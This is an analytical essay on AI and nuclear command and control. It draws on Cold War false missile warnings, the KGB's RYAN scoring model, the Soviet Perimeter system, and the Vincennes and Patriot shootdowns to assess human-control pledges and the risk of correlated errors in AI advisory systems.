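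States have made little progress since then. Before the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* relayed a South China Morning Post report that the three countries were discussing an agreement on human control of nuclear use. The summit declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but does not mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) note in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the dialogue had no timetable. President Vladimir Putin said after the summit that nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions.

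States without nuclear weapons are still pressing for full human control over the weapons that others possess. In early December 2026, 75 states called for it at a meeting under the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states did not attend, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

### Do the pledges settle the matter?

Some people think the promises deal with the main danger, a machine launching nuclear weapons by itself. No leader seems to want that, so none has much reason to cheat. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, reassured the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up decisions, but that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

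This argument is fairly convincing for a deliberate decision to automate launch. Even Shanahan, who worries about AI in nuclear operations, thinks that giving a machine launch authority is relatively easy to forbid. But automation still has some appeal because, as Erskine and Miller note, it could in principle strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more certain. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for much the same reason.

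Erskine and Miller object that a human in the loop may only endorse a computer's conclusion. Suppose that during a crisis a program combines satellite data with intercepted messages and estimates that an attack is 90 per cent likely. The president has six minutes, can't inspect the calculation and hears the same figure from three advisers, who all got it from the program. If the president then gives the order, reads out the right code and sends an authentic message to the crews, a human has made the decision, as every pledge requires.

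Erskine and Miller doubt that leaders in this position could understand the system they were relying on or audit its output. They cite Leins and Kaspersen, who argue that no single person can understand and oversee complex AI systems. That is a very high standard, since no president understands all the engineering of a radar. A leader does not need to know how every component works, but someone must be able to tell the leader how often the system is wrong, in what conditions, and what evidence would contradict its output. Perhaps nobody can answer those questions well for a situation that has never occurred.

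AI could also mislead a president without being part of the nuclear command system. Shanahan describes how an error might spread from ordinary intelligence software through connected systems, or how an adversary might fabricate a video of a political leader during a crisis. He recommends that governments map all the systems that could influence a nuclear decision, including their most likely and most dangerous effects, and test them with teams acting as the enemy. He accepts that no existing simulation can reproduce the whole system in a real crisis.

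The pledges also don't define "human control". In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University calls for a shared definition because China and the United States could use the same words to justify different degrees of automation. One government might mean that a general reviews the raw sensor data, while the other might mean that he only clicks "approve". No government has officially endorsed his proposal. A summary of the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that states need to turn a broad principle into operational safeguards.

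Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests there may be more room for agreement on AI and nuclear weapons together than on either subject separately. The pledges partly support this, since rivals have agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But they have been much less willing to accept scrutiny of how advice reaches those people.

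### What a lock can and cannot prevent

A permissive action link prevents people from using a nuclear weapon without the code. It does not protect against a president ordering the weapon's use because of bad advice. This limits the lessons we can draw from nuclear safeguards for decision-support systems, since a stronger lock would not improve the advice.

The two-person rule seems more promising, because it uses one person's judgement to check another's. But it works only if the two judgements are independent. Two launch officers are unlikely to lose their judgement at the same time, but analysts who use the same software can easily receive the same wrong answer from it. Having a second analyst approve a machine's summary would therefore add little. An analyst who examined the original data before seeing the machine's conclusion would be a better check, though a slower one.

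Authentication also carries over in part. Launch crews check a message's codes before trusting it, even if it looks official. A leader's staff could likewise require proof of where images, recordings and intelligence reports came from. This would help against a forged video, but not against a correctly labelled report from an AI model that had misinterpreted the evidence.

Nuclear safeguards fit automated self-defence better, because they control acts. A government could build a cyber defence that cannot strike foreign servers until two officials have entered codes, but the system would lose some of the speed the government wanted from it. If the government chose to authorise strikes in advance, Eisenhower's instructions would be a useful model, because they named who could act and in what circumstances. They are also a warning, because it took about a decade to correct a plan that could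 have led to a full nuclear attack in response to an accident.

The US government owned its warheads and could order locks for them, but it still took 35 years to extend them from the weapons in Europe to the missile submarines. A government that relies on a private company's AI model has less power to order a safeguard, and the company may replace the model long before the safeguard is ready.

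## What did false warnings of nuclear attack teach?

A launch crew can check that an order is genuine, but the president who gave it may have believed a false warning. During the Cold War, warnings of attack came through computers that combined satellite and radar reports and showed officers how many missiles seemed to be on the way. The computers could not launch anything and affected events only through the people who read their screens, which makes them the closest nuclear parallel to AI that advises leaders. They also gave false alarms, and the US government has since released many of its records of the ones in 1979 and 1980.

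### From the satellite to the president

After two alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater to investigate. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe how a warning would travel:

1. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch.
2. Ground radars detect the missile itself, within minutes if a submarine fired it and several minutes later if it came from Soviet territory.
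3. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, analyse the data. They send the results to the Pentagon's command centre, its alternate in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and one set of radars also report to all four posts directly.
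4. If the data are ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts confer by telephone in a missile display conference.
5. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They can order steps to protect the forces.
6. If the threat persists, a missile attack conference brings in the president.

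The first two steps provide the two-sensor rule, which engineers call dual phenomenology. Before believing that an attack is under way, officers look for agreement between two kinds of sensor that measure different physical things. Sunlight may fool a heat sensor and falling space debris may fool a radar, but one cause is unlikely to fool both. The rule guides judgement but, unlike a coded lock, doesn't physically stop a president from acting on one sensor's report.

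Officers used a similar check on 3 October 1979. At four in the morning, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, that one of three West Coast radars had reported with "high confidence" that a submarine's missile would land off Oregon. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but did not because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom noted that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but that the data would have been too uncertain for a confident decision.

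Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences over eighteen months:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences dealt with real physical events, such as heat sources that resembled a missile, or with changes to the sensors. Designers could have reduced the number of alarms by making the satellites less sensitive, but the satellites might then have missed a launch. NORAD's spokesmen thought that computer and communications faults, a separate problem, produced false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of them before June 1980.

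### Why minutes matter

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, and a submarine-launched missile can take much less. Missiles in fixed silos may not survive an attack, so planners wanted the president to be able to launch them on warning, before the attack arrived. Supporters argue that an enemy who knows this cannot expect to destroy the silos before the missiles launch.

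Launching before the first explosions removes a very reliable check. A government that waits for them can tell that an alarm was false when nothing happens. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) reports former launch officer Bruce Blair's view that safeguards of this kind weakened once the option of launching early entered American war plans in the late 1970s.

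Bombers allow more caution because their crews can turn back, but they too have to leave their bases before missiles arrive. In the 1950s and 1960s, the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air. By 1980 it kept them on the ground. Defense Secretary Harold Brown therefore had to accept that any missile warning, however unlikely, would raise their alert status, as he explained to President Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (Brown 1980). Ending the airborne patrols removed one danger but made the bomber force more sensitive to false alarms.

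### November 1979: the test that looked real

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. A later account by the National Security Archive gives a total of 1,400 missiles. The pattern was convincing because it came from a test scenario that simulated an attack.

According to Brown's report to the president, included in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), within a minute officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had compared the display with data directly from the sensors. The satellites were working normally, and neither they nor the radars showed any launches. Brown reported that a threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, measured from when the test data appeared to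 when NORAD gave its assessment.

By then ten fighters had taken off. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war had also taken off, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear force had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists maintains that missile crews did go on high alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown wrote within days and had the military's reports, which favours his version, but he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

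Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because software being tested on NORAD's computers had somehow reached the live display. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

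NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests but was refused the money. After the alarm, Brown banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. The government then built a separate test centre for $16 million.

The alarm also led the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to write to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Press reports that American leaders had not been told of the alarm especially worried him. The US government called his message inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, had argued for a milder reply because false alerts were not rare and he feared complacency about them.

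### June 1980: twos among the zeros

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, whose own screens were clear, but Strategic Air Command still ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memoranda to Carter, reports that the missile count at Strategic Air Command jumped to 200. Six minutes after the first false display, the screen showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the early-warning radars. Another six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and then 220 land-based missiles that had apparently all landed.

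According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers disbelieved the warning for three reasons: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks. Brown said it took them two or three minutes to recognise the error. The formal alert lasted about half an hour, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

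The fault was in a 46-cent chip. NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message to prove that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some zeros with twos, and NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of what they were sending.

Engineers installed a software trap to catch the error if it returned. On 6 June, NORAD was running the system in its earlier configuration to find the fault when the error came back, and the trap failed to stop it. Bomber crews started their engines again. This time NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes.

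NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer resembled a warning, added checks on outgoing data and gave its own staff a display of what the other posts received. According to a NORAD briefing paper, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), Strategic Air Command also changed its rules so that it would prepare its forces only after NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or data had arrived directly from the sensors.

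The best-known story about these alarms may date from 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates placed this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 1980. The hour fits June, and Odom did listen to the conference call that night. If the story is accurate, it shows that a correction can reach a leader more slowly than the alarm did, since Brzezinski still believed in the attack long after the duty officers had stopped.

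### September 1983: five missiles over Russia

No comparable Soviet records are public for the alarm of 26 September 1983. Outsiders know about it mainly from interviews with Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, and the recollections of General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces. The journalist David Hoffman tells the story in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

Shortly after midnight, in a bunker south of Moscow, a computer reported that satellites had detected an American missile launch. It then reported four more and rated the information highly reliable. Relations with Washington were very bad. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Soviet intelligence was running a programme called RYAN to look for signs of a surprise attack.

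Petrov asked the specialists who watched the satellites' images, and they could not see any missiles. He also thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system, which had entered service only the year before. Within minutes he told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later put the odds that he was right at about fifty-fifty. Ground radars could not have detected missiles until about 15 minutes after launch, and they never detected any.

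Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had looked like rocket engines from the satellite's angle. The Soviet Union revised the software and later added satellites in a different orbit to view the missile fields from more than one direction. Petrov received a reprimand for not keeping his log during the alarm.

Petrov had no power to launch missiles, and Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the leadership would have retaliated on a satellite warning alone, so Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war, as popular accounts often claim. Still, his report kept his superiors from having to make the decision under greater pressure. Petrov's reasoning was sensible, but it depended on the belief that an American attack would start with many missiles. A real attack that started with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts might have looked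 much like the false alarm.

Newly deployed sensors seem prone to false warnings. In 1960, the National Security Archive recounts, a recently built American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and set off a warning of a missile attack. Officers reportedly took comfort in knowing that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which was useful evidence because it did not depend on the radar.

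### Did the system work?

Brown thought the events of November 1979 were reassuring overall, because people had found and corrected the errors before anything irreversible happened. Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion about June 1980, writing that "the human part correctly evaluated" the false information. They considered it prudent to have started the bombers' engines, since many more decisions would have to follow before any bomber attacked.

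Some organisational scholars would expect such a result. Todd La Porte and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work with few serious accidents. They attributed this safety record to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of taking small errors seriously. NORAD's officers had practice, having taken part in thousands of conferences.

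The opposing view starts with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are to be expected in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little chance to intervene. Safeguards can create new ways to fail because they add parts. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a metal plate installed for safety came loose in 1966 and blocked the coolant, melting some of the fuel.

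The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear forces. He found more support for Perrow than he had expected. In one of his cases, from the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force turned a radar in New Jersey towards Cuba for extra warning. On 28 October 1962, its operators were running a test tape of an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon. They reported a missile heading for Tampa, Florida, and NORAD learned that the report was false only after the expected explosion did not occur.

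The alarms of June 1980 fit this argument well. The message that carried the false numbers was meant to ensure that the warning lines were safe, and the second alarm came from an attempt to diagnose the first. Sagan also points out that the alarms might have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

Officials' own words give some support to his claim that organisations resist learning from such events. In early June 1980, Brown told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that he had lost further confidence in the computers. He wanted complete honesty inside the government but as little publicity as possible. A week later he proposed telling questioners that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause. That answer omitted the warning in his first memorandum that people who had seen repeated false alarms might ignore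 a real one. Hart and Goldwater, who noticed an "air of confusion" after officers had identified the error on 3 June, also asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack that began amid stray data.

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), identified causes of the alarms beyond the chip, namely procedural errors and a lack of software checks on outgoing messages. It also found wider weaknesses in the system, which had 84 computers and more than ten million instructions. Eight contractors and four contract offices had shared its development, and only one of those offices was at NORAD. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force had made NORAD use standard military computers that could not meet its needs. Hart and Goldwater blamed outdated equipment on slow purchasing rules, but GAO found no evidence that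 those rules had caused either the delays or the alarms.

Some of the weaknesses remained after the scandal. GAO (1985) found that the warning system still used incompatible computers, and GAO officials told Congress that American forces had earlier come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

The number of disasters cannot show which reading is right, because there were so few serious alarms. If each of the four threat assessment conferences had carried a one in ten chance of catastrophe, there would still have been about a two in three chance that all four ended safely. The records do show that people caught the errors, mainly by checking sensors whose data had not passed through the faulty equipment. Brown's confidence in human judgement was therefore partly confidence in the direct lines to those sensors. In November 1979, when the attack on the screen looked real, an equally calm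 officer without those lines would have had much less evidence to judge it by.

### When two sources are really one

A government could apply the two-sensor rule to AI by requiring two systems to agree before concluding that an attack was under way. The protection this gave would depend on whether the systems made mistakes independently of each other.

As an invented example, suppose that two systems each give a false alarm once in every 1,000 watches and always detect a real attack. Real attacks come once in every 100,000 watches. If the systems' errors are independent, the probability that both give a false alarm in the same watch is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Ten million watches would contain about 100 real attacks and ten false double alarms, so when both systems reported an attack, they would be right about 91 per cent of the time.

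Now suppose that a tenth of each system's false alarms come from a shared cause, such as a gap in their shared training data. That cause alone produces a false double alarm in one watch in 10,000. Ten million watches would contain about 1,000 false double alarms and the same 100 real attacks, so a double alarm would be right only about 9 per cent of the time.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | False double alarms in ten million watches | Chance that a double alarm is real |
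|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 110 | 48% |
| 10% | 1,008 | 9% |
| 50% | 5,003 | 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 1% |

Each system's accuracy is the same in every row, so a leader who knew only the individual error rates could not tell whether the systems' agreement was strong evidence or almost worthless.

Programs built separately can still make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program was reliable on its own, but over a million tests the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the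 same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to have closely matched errors even when different companies had built them. Exam questions are very different from satellite data, so the 60 per cent figure may not apply there, but it is a reason not to assume that a system from a second supplier would provide an independent check.

Two AI systems trained on the same data therefore cannot independently confirm an attack. Using one system for radar data and another for infrared images would come closer to meeting the old rule, provided that people trained and tested them separately. If a single model interpreted both, the government would still have two kinds of sensor but would lose much of the benefit. One remedy, suggested by the direct lines of 1979, is to let officers see the sensor data without going through the model and to train them to read it.

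This remedy works less well for advice about an enemy's intentions. A missile gives off heat and reflects radar waves, but no instrument can detect a decision to attack next week. Such a prediction is also harder to disprove than a missile warning, which is proved false within half an hour if nothing lands. If a predicted attack doesn't come, the enemy may have changed its mind or may never have planned one. Officers would therefore get little of the practice that made NORAD's staff good at spotting errors. The errors might also be harder to spot, because a language model can produce a fluent explanation for a mistaken conclusion, while a faulty chip at NORAD produced absurd numbers.

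AI could also improve warning systems. A model might correctly identify sunlight on clouds that an older program would report as a launch, which would spare officers some of the thousands of routine conferences. But its designers would face the same trade-off as the satellite designers, because a model that filters out more false alarms may also filter out a real warning.

### Limiting what a warning may be used for

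Benjamin Zala, a scholar of nuclear politics, proposes limiting the purposes for which states may use AI-assisted warning. In *Should AI stay or should AI go?* (2024), he separates the ways AI could make nuclear rivals more likely to strike first from the ways it could steady relations between them. He considers both informal arrangements between states and formal arms control.

One such limit could be modelled on the American response to false alarms. Strategic Air Command could justify starting engines on a doubtful warning because its crews could switch them off again. A government might similarly allow an AI-assisted warning to wake officials, start a conference or send people to look at the original data, but forbid its use as grounds for a launch. Retaliation would require sensor evidence that people had read for themselves. It would also help to follow Hart and Goldwater's advice to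 keep the people who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who respond to it.

Such a limit would be harder to follow than to write, because a president who has heard that an attack is likely cannot set that knowledge aside while waiting for better evidence, and a policy of launch on warning leaves little time to wait. Foreign governments could not see whether a rival was following the limit, but they might see the rival's precautions. In 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers could read an American alert as a threat and respond with their own, starting a chain reaction. An official replied that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

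## Have machines been given part of the decision before?

In the early 1980s, while American officers were learning to recognise false missile warnings, Soviet intelligence was trying to predict an attack long before any missile was launched, partly with a computer model. That model is the nearest Cold War equivalent of software that advises leaders on going to war. The closest cases for automated self-defence are a Soviet system for retaliating after the leaders had been killed and the computer-controlled missiles that protect ships and bases from aircraft.

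### A score for the balance of power

The model belonged to the RYAN programme, sometimes called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Much of the public evidence about its computer comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board had read hundreds of documents and interviewed American and British officials. The US government declassified the review in 2015, but parts remain blacked out, including many that would identify sources.

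According to the board, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. The KGB had told the Politburo, the small group that ran the country, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a model. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack by surprise if it became much stronger than the Soviet Union. The model therefore compared the two countries' strength and did not measure American intentions directly.

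Its database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly drawn from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee contributed secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The software combined these data into a single score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month.

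| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to one passage, the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks, but the surrounding text is blacked out, so readers cannot judge where this claim came from. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the score or that the model was linked to military operations. But it suspected that Soviet leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers, found a number persuasive.

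The score must have depended heavily on the weights, which are not public. In an invented example with only two inputs, Soviet military strength is 90 per cent of the American level and the Soviet economy is 30 per cent. If the military input has weight *w*, the score is 90*w* + 30(1 − *w*). Equal weights give 60, which the KGB considered safe. A military weight of one quarter gives 45, and one sixth gives 40. Neither country changes in this example, so a leader who saw only the monthly score could have mistaken a change in the weights for a national decline.

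Better weights would not have fixed the underlying assumption that military superiority leads to attack. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, so superiority alone was a poor predictor. A government buying a modern prediction system could make the same mistake by treating an adversary's capabilities as a measure of its intentions.

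### Asking agents for confirmation

RYAN also relied on people. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He gave a special KGB institute until November to tell officers abroad what to look for, although its staff asked for more time.

In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent detailed instructions to its stations in NATO countries. Headquarters estimated that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the strike. Officers had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. Across the programme, headquarters asked for information on the aircraft the US president would use to command a war, movements of gold and rare paintings, and unusual activity at banks, slaughterhouses and post offices.

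According to the board, none of the political officers working on RYAN in London believed that an attack was close, but they still sent whatever seemed to fit their instructions. One officer reported a local campaign for blood donors because headquarters had listed blood drives as a possible sign of war, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting. In March 1984 the station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB reports did not normally name their specific sources, so the reader in Moscow could not easily tell that the information came from a newspaper.

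A sign is useful only if it appears more often before an attack than at other times. Blood drives happen all the time, and the KGB had no earlier American nuclear attack to compare them with. Reports of more blood drives were therefore not evidence that war was more likely, but anxious leaders kept requesting reports, and the reports made them more anxious. AI could speed up this cycle, since software can search millions of documents for anything that matches a list. It could also break the cycle if it recorded where each item came from and how common such items are in peacetime, information that Moscow needed but did not get.

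### How close was war in November 1983?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Their scenario began with a Soviet invasion of Western Europe and ended in nuclear war. NATO held such an exercise every year, but the National Security Archive lists several features that were new in 1983. The wider series of exercises included an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Commands moved to alternative war headquarters, and people mistakenly called bomber flights nuclear "strikes".

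Soviet forces reacted more strongly than in earlier years. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions, and some units moved nuclear weapons from storage by helicopter and kept aircraft ready to take off within 30 minutes. From 4 to 10 November they suspended nearly all other flights, probably to have as many aircraft as possible available for combat.

The suspension began before Able Archer. The historian Gordon Barrass wrote that the exercise began on 2 November, but a letter to the journal *Survival*, reprinted in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), disputes his dates using a US Air Force report from the time. According to the board, the suspension began early because Soviet commanders expected the exercise sometime between 3 and 11 November and prepared in advance.

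The board concluded that the fear was real and that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It also admitted that the depth of the fear was hard to judge and that American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war.

The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that there was no near miss. Using archives from across the former Soviet bloc, he finds that RYAN was still a research project. Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues a month before Able Archer that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. Officials did not settle the final list of 292 warning signs until 1986. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, thought the whole effort was a waste of time.

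Miles also traces most accounts of a near war to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. In their memoirs, Soviet leaders treat the Korean airliner that their forces shot down that September as the dangerous episode and do not mention Able Archer. Andropov had told the head of the East German security service in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one. Other historians who doubt the popular story include Mark Kramer, Raymond Garthoff, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny.

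The case against a Soviet plan to strike first is strong, but it explains the military alert less fully, and American intelligence observed that alert without Gordievsky's help. Omission from memoirs is also weak evidence about a secret that few people knew, and most of the KGB's archives are closed.

The two accounts of RYAN may partly describe different things. The board's scoring model compared national strength, whereas Miles's documents mostly concern a computerised system for analysing signs of an attack. The scoring model could have been running while that system was unfinished. Even so, the lowest published score dates from 1984, and no public document shows that a computer result caused the alert in November 1983. RYAN is therefore a good precedent for a flawed advisory system reaching a country's leaders, but it does little to show that such a system nearly started a war.

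On the American side, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness. The board thought he and his colleagues had acted correctly, but on instinct, since nobody had told them what a frightened Soviet Union might look like. It recommended that analysts weigh each interpretation both by how likely it is and by how much damage would follow if leaders wrongly rejected it. An analyst in 1984 could then have called the Soviet fear improbable and still advised caution. Software that gives a president only the most likely explanation would leave out the damage that could come from wrongly rejecting the others.

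### Perimeter, the "dead hand"

The Soviet Union also prepared for the possibility that an attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. Its system, Perimeter, entered service in 1985. Most public knowledge of it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear communications, and from writers who interviewed him and other veterans, including Bruce Blair and David Hoffman. In their account it worked in roughly this way:

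1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff activated the system and gave advance permission for retaliation.
2. Sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by measuring light, radiation, shock waves in the ground and air pressure.
3. A few duty officers in a deep bunker checked whether the permission was in place, whether they had lost contact with the leadership, and whether the sensors showed explosions.
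4. If all three conditions held, the officers launched special rockets. These flew across the country transmitting launch orders to the nuclear missiles that had survived.

On this account, people decided to activate Perimeter, and officers in the bunker took the last step. Those officers had very little discretion, though one might still have refused. Perimeter resembles the advance authority that Eisenhower gave his commanders, with sensors helping to establish that the conditions were met.

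Other accounts leave out the officers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), a former US arms control official, writes that a "robot brain" was apparently designed to launch the remaining arsenal by itself. In interviews that a Pentagon contractor held with Soviet veterans in the early 1990s, one general described an automatic system, while a missile designer recalled that engineers had proposed automatic launch and the military leadership had rejected it. Hoffman's sources also told him that Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

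There is fairly good evidence that Perimeter exists and that its command rockets were tested in November 1984. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still on duty. There is much less evidence for claims about its present sensors, how automated it is, or any use of AI.

Yarynich saw Perimeter as a safeguard against haste. A leader who was sure of retaliation could wait out a doubtful warning, because the system required explosions, not just radar tracks. This is a serious argument, given how many false warnings there were. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not deter an enemy who had never heard of it. A nuclear accident combined with a communications failure during a crisis might also have met the system's conditions without any attack.

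### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Machines have taken part in decisions to fire for longer in air defence, because a missile can reach a ship within seconds of appearing on radar. Many warships carry a close-in gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. Ford argues that people already accept such machines and that what matters is when and within what limits they may act. Two official inquiries show how hard it is to divide the work well between people and machines.

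On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, Captain Will Rogers ordered his crew to fire two missiles at the airliner, and all 290 people on board died.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, could compare the crew's reports with recordings from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons-control system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code, but the crew had told the captain it was descending towards the ship and picking up speed. One operator had also reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, possibly because his equipment had picked up another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

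Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat. But the displays made the mistake easier, because the large screens did not show altitude and operators had to compare successive altitude readings on a small one. The investigation recommended improving the displays.

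On 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing its two crew. An American F-16 later fired at a Patriot battery after its pilot mistook the battery's radar for an enemy's. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The classification rules covered such missiles worldwide and took too little account of what Iraq had. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the Patriot battery lacked some of its communications equipment, which left its crew with a poorer picture of the air traffic around them. The battery's crew believed the software and fired in what they took to be self-defence.

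A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot was poor at identifying friendly aircraft and that its batteries did not share enough information. It also found that their procedures were largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. Those procedures suited a massive missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. Patriot wrongly shot down two of these aircraft, which is a low rate per flight but 18 per cent of its eleven targets. The panel wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

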